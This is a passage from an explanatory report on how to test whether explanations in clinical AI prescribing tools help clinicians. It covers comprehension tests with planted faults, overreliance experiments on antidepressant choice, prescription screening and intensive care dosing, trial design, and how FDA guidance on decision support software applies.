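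The FDA (2024), which regulates medical devices in the US, requires makers of sepsis tools like this one to show that the intended users can interpret the results correctly. Here, the maker has to show this for both the score and the reasons for it.

The 240 assessments also came from only 30 people. If one clinician made all five errors, that person misread most of the screens they assessed, which would be more worrying than five people making one error each. A team should therefore report results for each participant as well as the total. The unanimous reports of better understanding are even less informative, because a question that everyone answers the same way can't distinguish a good explanation from a poor one.

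### Three explanations of one heart-failure case

In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) compared explanation formats by interviewing 15 cardiovascular professionals in Germany: 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist. The model used seven blood values to estimate the risk that a patient's heart failure was about to worsen. Its output was an early warning, not drug advice, although a doctor might adjust medication in response.

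Every participant saw the same prediction explained in three ways: a SHAP bar chart, a table of three counterfactuals, and an Anchors rule with two conditions. The researchers varied the order and briefly introduced each format before asking about it. Twelve participants ranked SHAP first. Ten ranked Anchors last, and two ranked it first.

Participants liked the SHAP chart because they could take it in quickly. But seven of the 15 showed some confusion about it, mostly over its labels and units. One cardiologist said, "I have to admit, I don't know what a SHAP value is." A short explanation resolved the confusion over labels and units. Fourteen participants, including at least six of the seven who had been confused, said the chart improved their understanding of the prediction.

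Six participants misread the table of counterfactuals as a time series, taking its rows for successive measurements of one patient instead of separate possibilities. For the invented patient, a 20% risk without piperacillin-tazobactam and a 15% risk with normal creatinine could look like a risk that was falling over time. A doctor who read them that way might decide that no blood test was needed. Starting each row with "If" and adding the words "separate examples, not a sequence" would make this mistake less likely.

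Participants valued the counterfactuals as a guide to action, and six thought they could help in choosing treatment. One cardiologist said they showed "which therapeutic paths we should pursue to lower the patient's risk." Another warned that the table might prompt someone to give a blood transfusion just to raise the haemoglobin value. That worry was justified, because this model, like the one for kidney injury, only predicts outcomes. The first cardiologist's comment would count in the table's favour on a satisfaction questionnaire, but a comprehension test should mark it as an error.

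Most participants thought the Anchors rule gave too little information. It used only two blood values and covered every risk from 67% to 100%, so it couldn't help a doctor decide which of two high-risk patients to see first. Some participants liked its speed and thought it might suit a non-specialist or a discharge letter.

The rankings don't show that SHAP is the best method. Haas and colleagues compared a chart, a table and a sentence, each with a different amount of information, so participants may have just preferred a bar chart. Participants also saw only one case, and two experienced cardiologists had already checked that its explanations were clinically plausible. Ten participants said the SHAP chart matched their expectations. The interviews therefore can't show whether any of them would have noticed if the chart had given wrong reasons.

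### Other studies of preference

Haas and colleagues also describe a 2025 comparison in which ten clinicians reviewed ten real patients and a model's predictions of whether each would need hospital admission for COVID-19. The clinicians saw explanations from SHAP, a Bayesian network (a model that represents how variables depend on one another) and AraucanaXAI. They preferred SHAP because it seemed simpler. Clinicians who found an explanation easier to understand also tended to find it more useful for action. That could mean understanding helps people act, or that clinicians who like an explanation rate it highly on both questions.

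In the *Review Reports* published with their paper, De Corte, Verhaeghe and Ongenae (2025) discuss a dashboard for piperacillin dosing in intensive care. Seven physicians assessed it using five real cases. On average, they rated the completeness of its explanations at 7 out of 10 and their likelihood of using it at 6.29. They asked for help interpreting the SHAP charts and a display called leaf influence, which shows how past patients' data affected the prediction. The researchers suggest that future studies measure decision time, usability and how people interact with the screen. Those measures would be useful, but a physician could decide quickly and find the software easy to use while still misreading a chart.

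Questionnaires can lead to a better design even when they don't test understanding. *A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life* (Antoniadi, Galvin and colleagues, 2022) describes a survey of staff at an Irish clinic for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. The team's software predicted whether a patient had a low quality of life and explained the result with a SHAP force plot. Eight of the 28 staff replied. All eight wanted explanations with predictions, but their answers showed some uncertainty about whether they understood the ones they saw. The team replaced the force plot with a bar chart and added sentences describing each factor, partly because one respondent had suggested a short narrative. From these opinions, the team could learn that people were unsure, but not which part of the plot they had misread.

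### What satisfaction scales miss

Haas and colleagues based their interviews on the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, a questionnaire about how well an explanation meets the needs of the person who receives it. They adapted it into open questions on seven subjects:

- whether the explanation improves understanding of the prediction
- whether it has the right amount of detail
- whether anything is missing
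- whether it shows how to use the prediction in patient care
- whether it serves the clinician's goals
- what it conveys about the prediction's accuracy
- whether it helps the clinician recognise when to trust the model

These answers can help a designer because pharmacists who say an explanation has too much detail will probably stop reading it, even if they understood it in a test. Open questions also reveal problems the team didn't expect, such as the counterfactuals that looked like a time series.

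However, the scale's questions have no right answers, so a pharmacist can agree that an explanation is clear, complete and useful even when it describes the wrong patient. The questions on accuracy and trust are especially hard to answer from a single case, because a SHAP chart shows how the model arrived at an estimate but not how often such estimates are correct.

Average ratings from very small groups add little evidence about whether clinicians understand a display. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians gave SHAP explanations average ratings of 3.60 to 4.60 on seven questions. If one of the five changed an answer by one point, that question's average would move by 0.2.

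The feeling of understanding is still worth measuring if the team compares it with test results. After each factual question, participants can state how confident they are that their answer is right, from 0% to 100%. Then:

overconfidence = average confidence − percentage of answers that are correct

Suppose pharmacists are 90% confident on average about what happens when the invented patient stops piperacillin-tazobactam, but only 60% answer correctly. They are overconfident by 30 percentage points. This is more dangerous than if they were 60% confident, because pharmacists who know they're unsure are more likely to check.

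### A test protocol

The following protocol combines all four measures. The numbers are suggestions, and nobody has tested the protocol as a whole.

The team testing the display should recruit 30 prescribing doctors and 30 pharmacists who would use it, and analyse the two groups separately. It should exclude anyone who helped design the display. It should select names from the staff rota and arrange paid time for participants, because asking for volunteers by email would favour people who are interested in AI. Participants should receive only the introduction that every user will get after launch. If temporary doctors will use the display without training, the doctors in the test should have none either.

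Each participant sees 12 cases in random order, eight with sound explanations and four with planted faults. Doctors get 20 seconds to read each screen and pharmacists get two minutes, and then they answer the questions. Some cases should include a factor that lowers the risk, and at least two should have a model estimate that most clinicians wouldn't expect. Otherwise, participants could answer from medical knowledge without using the display.

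For the prediction questions, participants see the explanation in half of the sound cases and only the estimate in the other half. The team swaps the halves between participants, so every case appears both ways. If predictions are equally accurate without the explanation, clinicians have learned little about the model from it.

**Planted faults.** Each of the four faults should be one that a clinician could find on the screen or in the record:

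- The explanation lists a drug that the patient isn't receiving.
- The creatinine value in the explanation differs from the laboratory result.
- The contributions don't add up to the estimate.
- The text states that raised creatinine lowered the estimate, while the chart shows that it raised it.

Participants know that some explanations may be faulty but not how many. The team has to count false alarms as well, because someone who calls every explanation faulty will catch all four faults. A simple score is:

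detection score = percentage of faulty explanations flagged − percentage of sound explanations flagged

A pharmacist who flags three of the four faulty explanations (75%) and two of the eight sound ones (25%) scores 50 points, the difference between the two percentages. Flagging everything scores zero. Participants should also state what is wrong, so that a lucky guess doesn't count. Warning people about faults makes them more alert than they would be on a ward, so the score is probably the best the team can hope for.

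Before recruiting anyone, the team writes down which mistakes could harm a patient and how many it will accept. For the question about stopping the drug, the pass mark could be 28 correct answers out of 30 in each group. If only 80% of the hospital's doctors understood this point, a group of 30 would pass about 4% of the time, compared with about 12% if the pass mark were 27. However, with the stricter mark, a display that 95% of doctors understand would still fail about one time in five.

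The team could set a lower pass mark for less dangerous questions and require an average detection score of at least 50 points. A high satisfaction rating shouldn't make up for missing any of these marks.

After the test, the researchers show participants every planted fault and the correct explanation, so that nobody returns to the ward with a false belief about a drug. If the display fails, they look at which wrong answers participants chose. If many answered 25% to the question about stopping the drug, the researchers might move the trial result closer to the chart or replace the chart with a sentence. They then test the new version on different clinicians, because the first group already knows the answers.

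## Testing whether the display leads to better prescribing

A pharmacist can read every number on the invented patient's screen correctly and still approve a wrong dose when busy. A team therefore also has to compare what clinicians prescribe with and without the explanation, to see whether it improves their prescriptions.

### Measuring how far advice moves a dose

For doses, the usual measure is weight of advice. The formula given earlier used distances, which hide the direction of a change. With the signs kept, it becomes:

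weight of advice = (final dose − initial dose) ÷ (advised dose − initial dose)

Suppose a doctor plans to give a vasopressor at 0.10 mcg/kg/min, the AI advises 0.20, and the doctor settles on 0.15. The weight of advice is 0.05 ÷ 0.10, or 0.5. A doctor who stays at 0.10 scores 0, and one who adopts 0.20 scores 1. A doctor who moves away from the advice, to 0.08, scores −0.2, and one who goes past it, to 0.22, scores 1.2.

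The measure can give extreme scores when the first dose is close to the advice. A doctor who starts at 0.19, sees advice of 0.20 and then drops to 0.15 scores −4. Averaged with eight colleagues who each scored 0.5, that gives a mean of zero. If the first dose equals the advice, the formula divides by zero. A team can report the median instead of the mean, and should decide before the study how to treat cases where the doctor and the AI nearly agree.

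Weight of advice also doesn't measure how dangerous a change in dose is. If the AI wrongly advises 0.50, a doctor who starts at 0.10 and moves halfway toward the advice ends up at 0.30, three times the original dose. That doctor scores 0.5, the same as the doctor in the first example.

When a decision has no halfway point, such as whether to approve an order, researchers usually count how often clinicians accept the advice. That count includes clinicians who would have made the same choice anyway, so researchers need to compare it with how often clinicians who saw no advice made that choice.

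### Why a higher acceptance rate can mislead

Suppose an AI makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. When clinicians see only the recommendation, they accept 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Adding an explanation raises these figures to 90% and 60%.

| | Plain advice | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 64 | 72 |
| Right advice rejected | 16 | 8 |
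| Wrong advice accepted | 8 | 12 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 12 | 8 |
| **Correct decisions** | **76** | **80** |

Correct decisions rise from 76 to 80, but harmful acceptances rise from 8 to 12. The count of correct decisions assumes that clinicians who reject wrong advice then decide correctly, and that those who reject right advice decide incorrectly. Overall acceptance rises from 72% to 84%, which a company could present as growing trust in its product. But clinicians have become worse at telling right advice from wrong, as the gap between their acceptance rates for the two has shrunk from 40 percentage points to 30.

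The explanation prevents eight rejections of right advice but causes four acceptances of wrong advice, so patients are worse off with it if accepting wrong advice does more than twice as much harm as rejecting right advice. Accepting wrong advice about a blood test may do little harm, but wrongly giving a full dose of vancomycin to a patient whose kidneys are failing could easily do more than twice the harm of rejecting a correct dose.

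The result also depends on how often the AI is right. If only 50 of the 100 recommendations were right, the same acceptance rates would give 70 correct decisions with plain advice and 65 with the explanation. The two would do equally well if the AI were right two-thirds of the time. An experiment with an unrealistic share of wrong advice can therefore make a display look better or worse than it would be on a ward, so researchers should report the results for right and wrong advice separately.

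### Choosing an antidepressant

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest prescribing experiment with deliberately wrong advice. The study looked at psychiatric medication, and Nagendran and colleagues cite it as evidence that explanations didn't protect clinicians from poor recommendations.

The researchers recruited 220 US clinicians online, 195 of them psychiatrists. Each chose an antidepressant in 17 scenarios built from five invented patients. Five scenarios had no AI advice. The other 12 showed simulated advice, with the best drug at the top of the list in eight and a poor one in four. In one scenario, the poor choice was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure. Five experienced psychopharmacologists had rated 24 drugs for each patient as 0 (worst), 0.5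 (fair) or 1 (best), and a clinician's score in each scenario was the rating of the drug they chose.

The advice came in four versions: with no explanation, with a placebo sentence stating only that recommendations were based on the patient's diagnosis codes, with four items from the patient's history, or with prescribing rules such as favouring sedating drugs for people with insomnia. These were the average scores, compared with 0.357 when clinicians had no advice:

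| Explanation | With correct advice | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo sentence | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Items from the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Correct advice did not significantly change clinicians' scores, while wrong advice lowered them. As a result, clinicians averaged 0.356 with the AI, almost exactly what they scored without it. The simulated AI would have scored 0.667 on its own.

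Jacobs and colleagues conclude that explanations can worsen overreliance, because only wrong advice accompanied by items from the patient's history led to significantly lower scores than no advice. But to judge the effect of an explanation, the relevant comparison is with wrong advice given without one. Clinicians scored 0.298 with unexplained wrong advice, and the confidence intervals overlap heavily (0.250 to 0.345 without an explanation, 0.214 to 0.310 with items from the history). The experiment gives good evidence that wrong advice does harm and that none of the explanations clearly prevented it, but only weak evidence that listing items from the history made the harm worse.

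The sample also raises doubts. The researchers advertised on social media over two days and gave each participant a $20 gift card. A fifth of the participants described themselves as extremely familiar with machine learning, and they chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% among those with no familiarity. Jacobs and colleagues suggest that experience with machine learning may make clinicians less willing to use it. But some of these participants may simply have answered carelessly, since picking one of the 24 rated drugs at random would match the advice about 4% of the time, and accuracy also fell as familiarity rose. Careless answers would make both the AI and its explanations look less influential than they are.

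Each recommendation was also labelled as coming from a different model, so that clinicians couldn't form an opinion of one system over time. This kept the scenarios independent, but clinicians on a ward do learn which software to trust.

### Checking prescriptions

The closest evidence for pharmacists comes from *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration* (Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues, 2023), which tested four types of explanation with 41 medical practitioners. Some of the same researchers ran the think-aloud sessions on prescription screening described earlier. The fullest figures are in Naiseh's doctoral thesis, *C-XAI* (2021), which reports a study with the same design and number of participants (26 doctors and 15 pharmacists).

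Each participant screened ten prescriptions with a mock-up that recommended confirming or rejecting each one. Some of these recommendations were wrong. The screen showed no explanation, a global explanation of the model, a local explanation of the factors behind the recommendation, similar examples, or a counterfactual.

| Explanation | Agreed with the AI | Correct decisions | Rated understandability (1–5) |
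|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 60% | 2.0 |
| Global | 71% | 72% | 2.2 |
| Local | 70% | 71% | 2.4 |
| Similar examples | 68% | 72% | 3.4 |
| Counterfactual | 70% | 73% | 3.6 |

All four types of explanation significantly increased both agreement and correct decisions. This is the most favourable result for explanations in any of the prescribing experiments here. However, the explanations did not significantly change how often participants accepted wrong recommendations.

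Each condition had 82 decisions, and on average an explanation added about 16 acceptances and 10 correct decisions. If each condition had about the same number of wrong recommendations, an explanation added roughly 13 acceptances of right advice and three of wrong advice, since 13 + 3 = 16 and 13 − 3 = 10. This matches the pattern in the invented example, although the increase in harmful acceptances is small enough to be due to chance.

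The global explanation worked as well as the others, even though it described the model in general and gave participants no new reason to believe the recommendation for the patient in front of them. Perhaps having any explanation at all reassured them. Nagendran and colleagues describe an experiment with people who were not clinicians, in which both good and poor explanations made advice more influential. But the placebo sentence in the antidepressant experiment had no such effect. It may have been too obviously empty to reassure a psychiatrist.

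Participants also misread some of the explanations. In follow-up interviews, one participant who had seen that a blood test was the most influential factor wondered whether to screen prescriptions on that test alone. A pharmacist who did this would agree with the AI more often but check prescriptions less well.

### Setting doses in intensive care

In the 2023 experiment with 86 intensive care doctors, adding an explanation to the AI's advice had no detectable further effect on the doses they chose. The vasopressor results were similar to the fluid results given earlier. With advice, doctors' vasopressor doses differed by an average of 0.05 mcg/kg/min from those chosen without it, whether or not the advice came with an explanation.

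Each doctor prescribed for 16 patients, the first four for practice. A fourth version of the screen replaced the AI advice with a chart of the doses other doctors had given similar patients. Fluid doses with this chart differed from the unaided ones by 70 ml an hour, which was not statistically significant but not far below the 90 ml for AI advice. The measure ignores direction, so doses that happened to be higher or lower would also count as a "shift". Unlike weight of advice, it doesn't show that doctors moved toward the recommendation.

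The explanation was also weak. The AI Clinician had placed each patient in a group, and the screen listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the group's average. Like the later SHAP charts for the same system, the list explained the patient's group but not the dose. The experiment therefore shows only that this simple list didn't help, and other explanations might still affect dosing.

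An explanation could also make doctors follow good advice more and bad advice less without changing the average shift. The researchers couldn't check for this because they had no correct doses to compare with. In a later study, they deliberately made some of the advice dangerous.

### Dangerous advice at a simulated bedside

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, working monitors and a researcher acting as the nurse. Each physician treated six patients with sepsis. For each patient, they examined the mannequin and the records, chose doses of fluid and vasopressor, saw the AI's advice with four explanations, and chose again. They also said whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

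Four of the six recommendations were safe. The other two were extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaking heart valves and high blood pressure. The recommendation for the first patient was always safe, so that physicians had some reason to trust the system.

Physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. They would have either stopped or asked a senior colleague about 92% of the unsafe ones. The paper's abstract compares this 92% with the 29%, but the comparison is unfair because the 29% leaves out requests for a colleague's opinion.

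The remaining 8% is about six of 76 deliberately extreme recommendations. Physicians would probably miss subtler errors more often. They also need someone to escalate to. Junior physicians asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for senior ones, but a junior physician on a night shift may have nobody free to ask.

The doses physicians chose were less reassuring than their answers about stopping. After unsafe advice, they changed their vasopressor dose by an average of 0.08 mcg/kg/min, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. Weight of advice, the share of the distance they moved toward the recommended dose, did not differ significantly between the two. Because unsafe advice was further from what they had planned, a similar share meant a much bigger change. A physician can refuse to let a machine give a dangerous dose and still prescribe a higher dose because of it. Festor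 and colleagues found that the physicians most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for help, which would protect some patients.

The "nurse" also tried to talk each physician out of one decision about unsafe advice. Two of the 38, both junior, switched from rejecting the advice to accepting it. A colleague who trusts the software can therefore reverse a correct rejection, and tests of clinicians working alone can't detect this effect.

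Every recommendation in the simulation came with explanations, so the 83% can't be used to judge whether they helped. The eye-tracking results described earlier come from the 19 of these 38 physicians whose glasses recorded usable data. Nagendran and colleagues describe how an explanation is supposed to prevent harm: the physician sees unsafe advice, reads the explanation, finds it inadequate and rejects the advice. If this happened often, physicians should have spent more time on the explanations when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

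Physicians looked at an explanation 75 times on average when the advice was safe and 94 times when it was unsafe, but the study was so small that this difference could be due to chance. The study's conclusion that the explanations didn't "rescue" physicians is a reasonable description of its results, but the data don't rule out a useful effect.

A design flaw makes the result even harder to interpret. The explanations for each patient were the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so physicians couldn't tell from them that a dose was dangerous, however long they studied them. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest a larger experiment that would combine safe and unsafe advice with good, poor or no explanations.

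### Ratings and behaviour

The mismatch between ratings and prescribing in the 2023 dosing experiment has parallels in the other studies. In the simulation, ratings were unrelated to how often physicians looked at each explanation. Clinicians choosing antidepressants rated the AI about equally helpful with every type of explanation. In the prescription-screening study, the counterfactual explanation scored 1.5 points higher for understandability than the global one, but participants agreed with the AI almost equally often with each.

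There are several likely reasons. Doctors in the dosing experiment gave one rating at the end for all the explanations, but each prescription depended on the particular patient. People also have limited insight into what influenced them. And a useful explanation should sometimes make a clinician reject the advice, so even an accurate rating wouldn't necessarily rise with acceptance.

Asking clinicians what would build their trust has the same limitation. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a study of acute care, 79% of respondents agreed that understanding how an AI produces its outputs increases trust. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic as they tried out software that suggests which therapy programme suits a patient.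 The psychologists valued seeing the factors for and against each suggestion, but would rely on the tool only for low-risk tasks such as screening before an interview. Answers like these help a team predict whether clinicians will agree to use a display, but not what clinicians will do when the display is wrong.

Ratings aren't always uninformative, however. In a 2025 study of pregnancy scans, clinicians who found explanations helpful were the ones whose estimates improved.

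### Explanations that helped some clinicians and hurt others

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) studies a measurement made from images rather than prescribing. Nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's predictions, and finally with predictions and explanations. The explanations showed parts of the image beside similar parts of images from the model's training data.

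The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the predictions, and to 14.3 with the explanations. The second improvement was not statistically significant, and results varied widely between participants, some of whom became less accurate. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% when the explanations appeared, while another's fell from 97% to 69%.

Participants' ratings of the explanations predicted who would benefit (the correlation with the change in error was −0.74), but their age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not. With only ten participants, the true correlation could be anywhere from weak to very strong, so this result doesn't overturn the larger prescribing experiments. The findings may also differ because Nicolson and colleagues compared ratings with accuracy, while the dosing experiment compared them with adherence to advice.

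They also define appropriate reliance in a way that suits doses, where advice is rarely just right or wrong. Reliance is appropriate if a clinician moves toward the model when the model's first estimate was better than the clinician's, or ignores it when it was worse. Suppose the ideal vancomycin dose would produce an exposure of 500 mg·h/L, a pharmacist's planned dose would produce 620, and the AI's would produce 480. The pharmacist should move toward the AI's dose, but not if it would produce 750. By this measure, 66% of the clinicians' estimates showed appropriate reliance without explanations and 69% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

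The participants always saw the explanations last, after two rounds of practice, and estimating age by eye isn't part of their normal work. Still, a hospital testing a display should look at individual results. If seven pharmacists get better with the display and three get worse, the average may improve, but the patients of those three are at greater risk. Nothing known beforehand predicted which participants would get worse, so the hospital would have to find these pharmacists by monitoring their decisions.

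### What the reviews add

*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* found ten studies published up to March 2023. Explanations raised trust in five, had no significant effect in three, and could raise or lower it in two, both prescription-screening studies by Naiseh and colleagues. Most of the other studies were about medical images.

The count of five is weak evidence. One of the five studies surveyed 295 Taiwanese physicians and found that those who considered AI results more explainable were more willing to use them. The survey linked two opinions, and the physicians' general enthusiasm for AI could explain both. The review rated the risk of bias as moderate or worse in all ten studies.

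A larger review, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025), included 45 studies, each with at least 30 clinicians. Thirteen studies measured how explanations affected performance, which improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. Effects on trust were just as mixed.

The direction of the effect seems to depend partly on whether the advice was right. In two studies, explanations of wrong advice lowered clinicians' trust or their sense of understanding the AI, as a designer would want. In three others, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. The radiology and dermatology experiments with written rationales, described earlier, had similarly mixed results. Jackson and colleagues recommend aiming for trust only where it is warranted, but just five of their 45 studies measured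 attitudes, decisions and performance together.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, is somewhat more encouraging. In 11 of its 57 studies, clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence reasonably well, with benefits such as greater accuracy or more appropriate agreement with it. But three of the 11 also linked reliance on the AI to problems such as overreliance or seeking confirmation, particularly when the explanations were very reassuring or when time was short, as it is for clinicians prescribing on a ward round.

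Results from real care are harder to attribute to explanations. Jackson and colleagues cite deployments in which clinicians rejected advice that conflicted with their first judgement, so patients' outcomes did not change. The PETRUSHKA and Kenyan trials described earlier each compared a whole system with usual care. A third group in the PETRUSHKA trial, given the same ranked list of antidepressants without the reasons, would have isolated the effect of the explanations.

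### A trial that could show a benefit

A team can't deliberately give clinicians dangerous advice while they treat real patients, so it needs to run a simulation before a live trial. The following design uses the vancomycin and kidney-injury examples, with illustrative numbers.

The team randomly assigns clinicians to no AI, plain advice or advice with an explanation. Comparing the last two groups shows the effect of the explanation, and comparing them with the first shows whether the advice is worth having. The advice, its timing and its position on the screen must be the same in both AI groups. A fourth group could see plain advice with the latest laboratory results and their dates. If this group does as well as the one with the full explanation, most of the explanation's benefit probably comes from the dates, and the team can drop the chart.

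Each clinician handles 20 patient cases in random order, under realistic time limits. If the software is right 80% of the time in local testing, the 20 recommendations should include four wrong ones. Software with a lower error rate would need either more cases per clinician or a higher share of errors than occurs in practice, with the analysis weighted to correct for the difference.

**Planted errors.** The team feeds the faulty data to the real software and shows whatever explanation results. This avoids the flaw in the simulated ward, where the explanation stayed the same when the advice became unsafe. Some errors should be ones that the explanation could expose and others should not:

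| Error | Could the explanation expose it? | Harm if accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Full vancomycin dose based on a two-day-old creatinine, though the kidneys have since worsened | Yes, through the date | 8 |
| Dose calculated for 84 kg when the patient weighs 48 kg | Yes, through the weight | 6 |
| Low estimated risk of kidney injury, though urine output has fallen sharply | Only if the screen lists what the model leaves out | 5 |
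| Advice to replace piperacillin-tazobactam with a drug that doesn't treat the patient's infection | No | 9 |

If the explanation helps clinicians with the first two errors but makes them more likely to accept the last, the team needs a separate safeguard against that error, such as a rule that checks the antibiotic against the laboratory's culture results.

**Outcome.** Before the trial, a panel of doctors and pharmacists who don't know the results assigns harm points to each possible mistake, including rejecting right advice. The main outcome is the total:

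harm per 100 decisions = sum of (number of each mistake per 100 decisions × its harm points)

In the earlier example with 100 recommendations, suppose accepting wrong advice counts as 3 points of harm and rejecting right advice counts as 1. The total is 8 × 3 + 16 × 1 = 40 with plain advice and 12 × 3 + 8 × 1 = 44 with the explanation, so the explanation does more harm even though it produces more correct decisions. Because the points are judgements, the team should also report how far they would have to change to reverse the result. Here, accepting wrong advice would have to count as less than 2 points.

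Weight of advice, time per case and ratings are useful secondary measures. Calculating weight of advice requires asking clinicians for a dose before they see the AI's recommendation, which also makes them think about the case first. If the real display will show its advice immediately, the trial should do the same and measure influence by comparing doses with those of the group that had no AI.

The most important measure of a trial's size is the number of decisions clinicians make about wrong advice. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60% in how often clinicians accept wrong advice, a trial needs about 95 such decisions in each group. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% takes about 385 per group. If each clinician saw four wrong recommendations and every decision were independent, that would require 97 clinicians per group. But someone who accepts one piece of wrong advice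 is more likely to accept the next, so the real figure could be around 155 clinicians per group. The prescription-screening study had 82 decisions per type of explanation, and only some of those involved wrong advice, so it could easily have missed a dangerous increase.

If the explanation reduces harm in the simulation, the team can run a trial on real wards to compare it with advice shown without an explanation. The team should randomise whole wards, because a doctor who has learned from the explanations would use that knowledge when treating patients in the other group. Pharmacists who don't know which display a ward used can then review a sample of orders, identify the wrong advice and record how clinicians responded to it.

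A trial that measures patient outcomes needs far more patients. At the German hospital, 14% of patients developed kidney injury after it introduced dosing software. If that were the rate with plain advice and the explanation lowered it to 12%, detecting the difference would take about 4,400 patients in each group, and more once the team allows for patients on the same ward having similar care. A single hospital would probably have to use harmful prescribing errors as its main outcome and join with other hospitals to measure kidney injury.

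Kidney injury also needs a careful definition. If piperacillin raises creatinine without harming the kidneys, a display that persuades doctors to stop using it could appear to prevent kidney injury when it only lowers creatinine. The trial should also count dialysis, deaths and infections that treatment failed to cure. It should run for at least several months, since clinicians may pay less attention to explanations over time.

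## Meeting legal requirements and assigning responsibility

A display that improves prescribing in a trial still has to satisfy regulators. In the US, whether the software counts as a medical device can depend partly on the reasons it shows clinicians.

### The US test of independent review

Under a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, some clinical decision support falls outside the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that isn't legally binding, sets out how the agency interprets the law. To stay outside the definition, software has to meet four criteria:

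1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings.
2. It works from medical information, such as diagnoses, single test results and guidelines.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

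A company can still sell software that fails a criterion, but it has to follow the rules for devices, which may mean getting FDA authorisation first.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide:

- the intended use, users and patients
- the inputs, why they matter and what quality of data they require
- a plain-language description of the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies
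- relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected values

Developers can take another approach if clinicians can still review the basis for the advice. The January 2026 version also recommends showing the facts most relevant to the decision first and making further detail available, to avoid information overload. This supports a layered screen.

The FDA gives two examples of tools that rank drugs by searching a database of clinical studies, one for cancer and one for depression. The cancer tool can qualify as a non-device because it identifies the studies that best match the patient, provides their full reports and includes warnings from the drugs' labels. The depression tool is a device because it ranks treatments without providing the full reports or identifying the closest studies. A company that wanted to sell an antidepressant tool like PETRUSHKA in the US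 as a non-device would therefore need to show clinicians much more than the ranking.

Another example, about follow-up after a mammogram, comes closest to requiring an explanation of individual advice. The tool fails partly because clinicians can't find out which "key variables" influenced its recommendations. However, the guidance includes no test of whether the variables shown on a screen drove the output, so a plausible but unfaithful rationale could look compliant.

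The FDA also treats software for urgent decisions as failing the fourth criterion, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. One example is software that estimates the likelihood of digoxin poisoning and indicates an antidote for patients at high risk. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the agency still hasn't defined when a decision is "time-critical". FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a March 2026 town hall, adds only that software doesn't automatically fail because it predicts harm within 24 hours.

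### Applying the test to the invented patient

The following is a reading of the guidance, not a ruling by the FDA:

| Criterion | What the screen contains | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| No images or signals | Daily creatinine results and drug orders | Met |
| Medical information | Inputs with accepted links to kidney injury | Met, unless the model also uses the patient's ward |
| Recommendations, not directives | A risk estimate, a suggested test and an alternative | Met, or covered by the FDA's policy on single risk scores |
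| Independent review | Reasons, dated values, missing inputs and a trial result | Uncertain |

The FDA's examples of non-device software include software that interprets a hospital patient's daily metabolic panel, a set of blood tests that includes creatinine, even though repeated creatinine results might seem to form a signal. By contrast, the FDA counts several troponin readings over 24 hours, used to estimate the size of a heart attack, as a pattern. A program that uses several closely spaced vancomycin levels could be harder to classify than one that uses a daily creatinine.

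Using the patient's ward as an input is a problem because the FDA expects well-understood and accepted sources to support an input's relevance to patient care. The ward may help a model predict kidney injury, but no guideline is likely to list it as a cause.

The 35% estimate is a single, specific output, which can fail the third criterion. At the town hall, the FDA said it doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for a single risk score if giving one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Vancomycin dosing software that returns one dose has a weaker case for this exception, since several doses may be reasonable. Showing two or three doses with their expected exposures would fit the third criterion better.

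The fourth criterion is the hardest to judge. Deciding whether to repeat a creatinine test tomorrow isn't urgent, but the doctor has only 20 seconds on the ward round, and the FDA objects to urgent uses because clinicians have too little time to consider other information. The case for meeting the criterion is stronger with the pharmacist, who has two minutes. A developer could argue that the doctor can return to the screen later, but would need evidence that doctors do so.

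A comprehension test like the one described earlier would provide some of that evidence. The FDA doesn't recommend specific usability tests, but it may ask for results if it doubts that users can review the advice independently.

The screen's first view should also include a line such as "For adults in hospital who are taking vancomycin. Not for emergencies." The separate page on the model should describe the validation studies and the quality of data the software needs. The sentence about cefepime should link to the full ACORN report.

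Software that uses a language model to write the rationale can still qualify as a non-device. According to the FDA, such software may meet the fourth criterion if it sufficiently enables independent review. A fluent paragraph of reasons would not help a pharmacist with that review unless it linked to the creatinine result and the trial.

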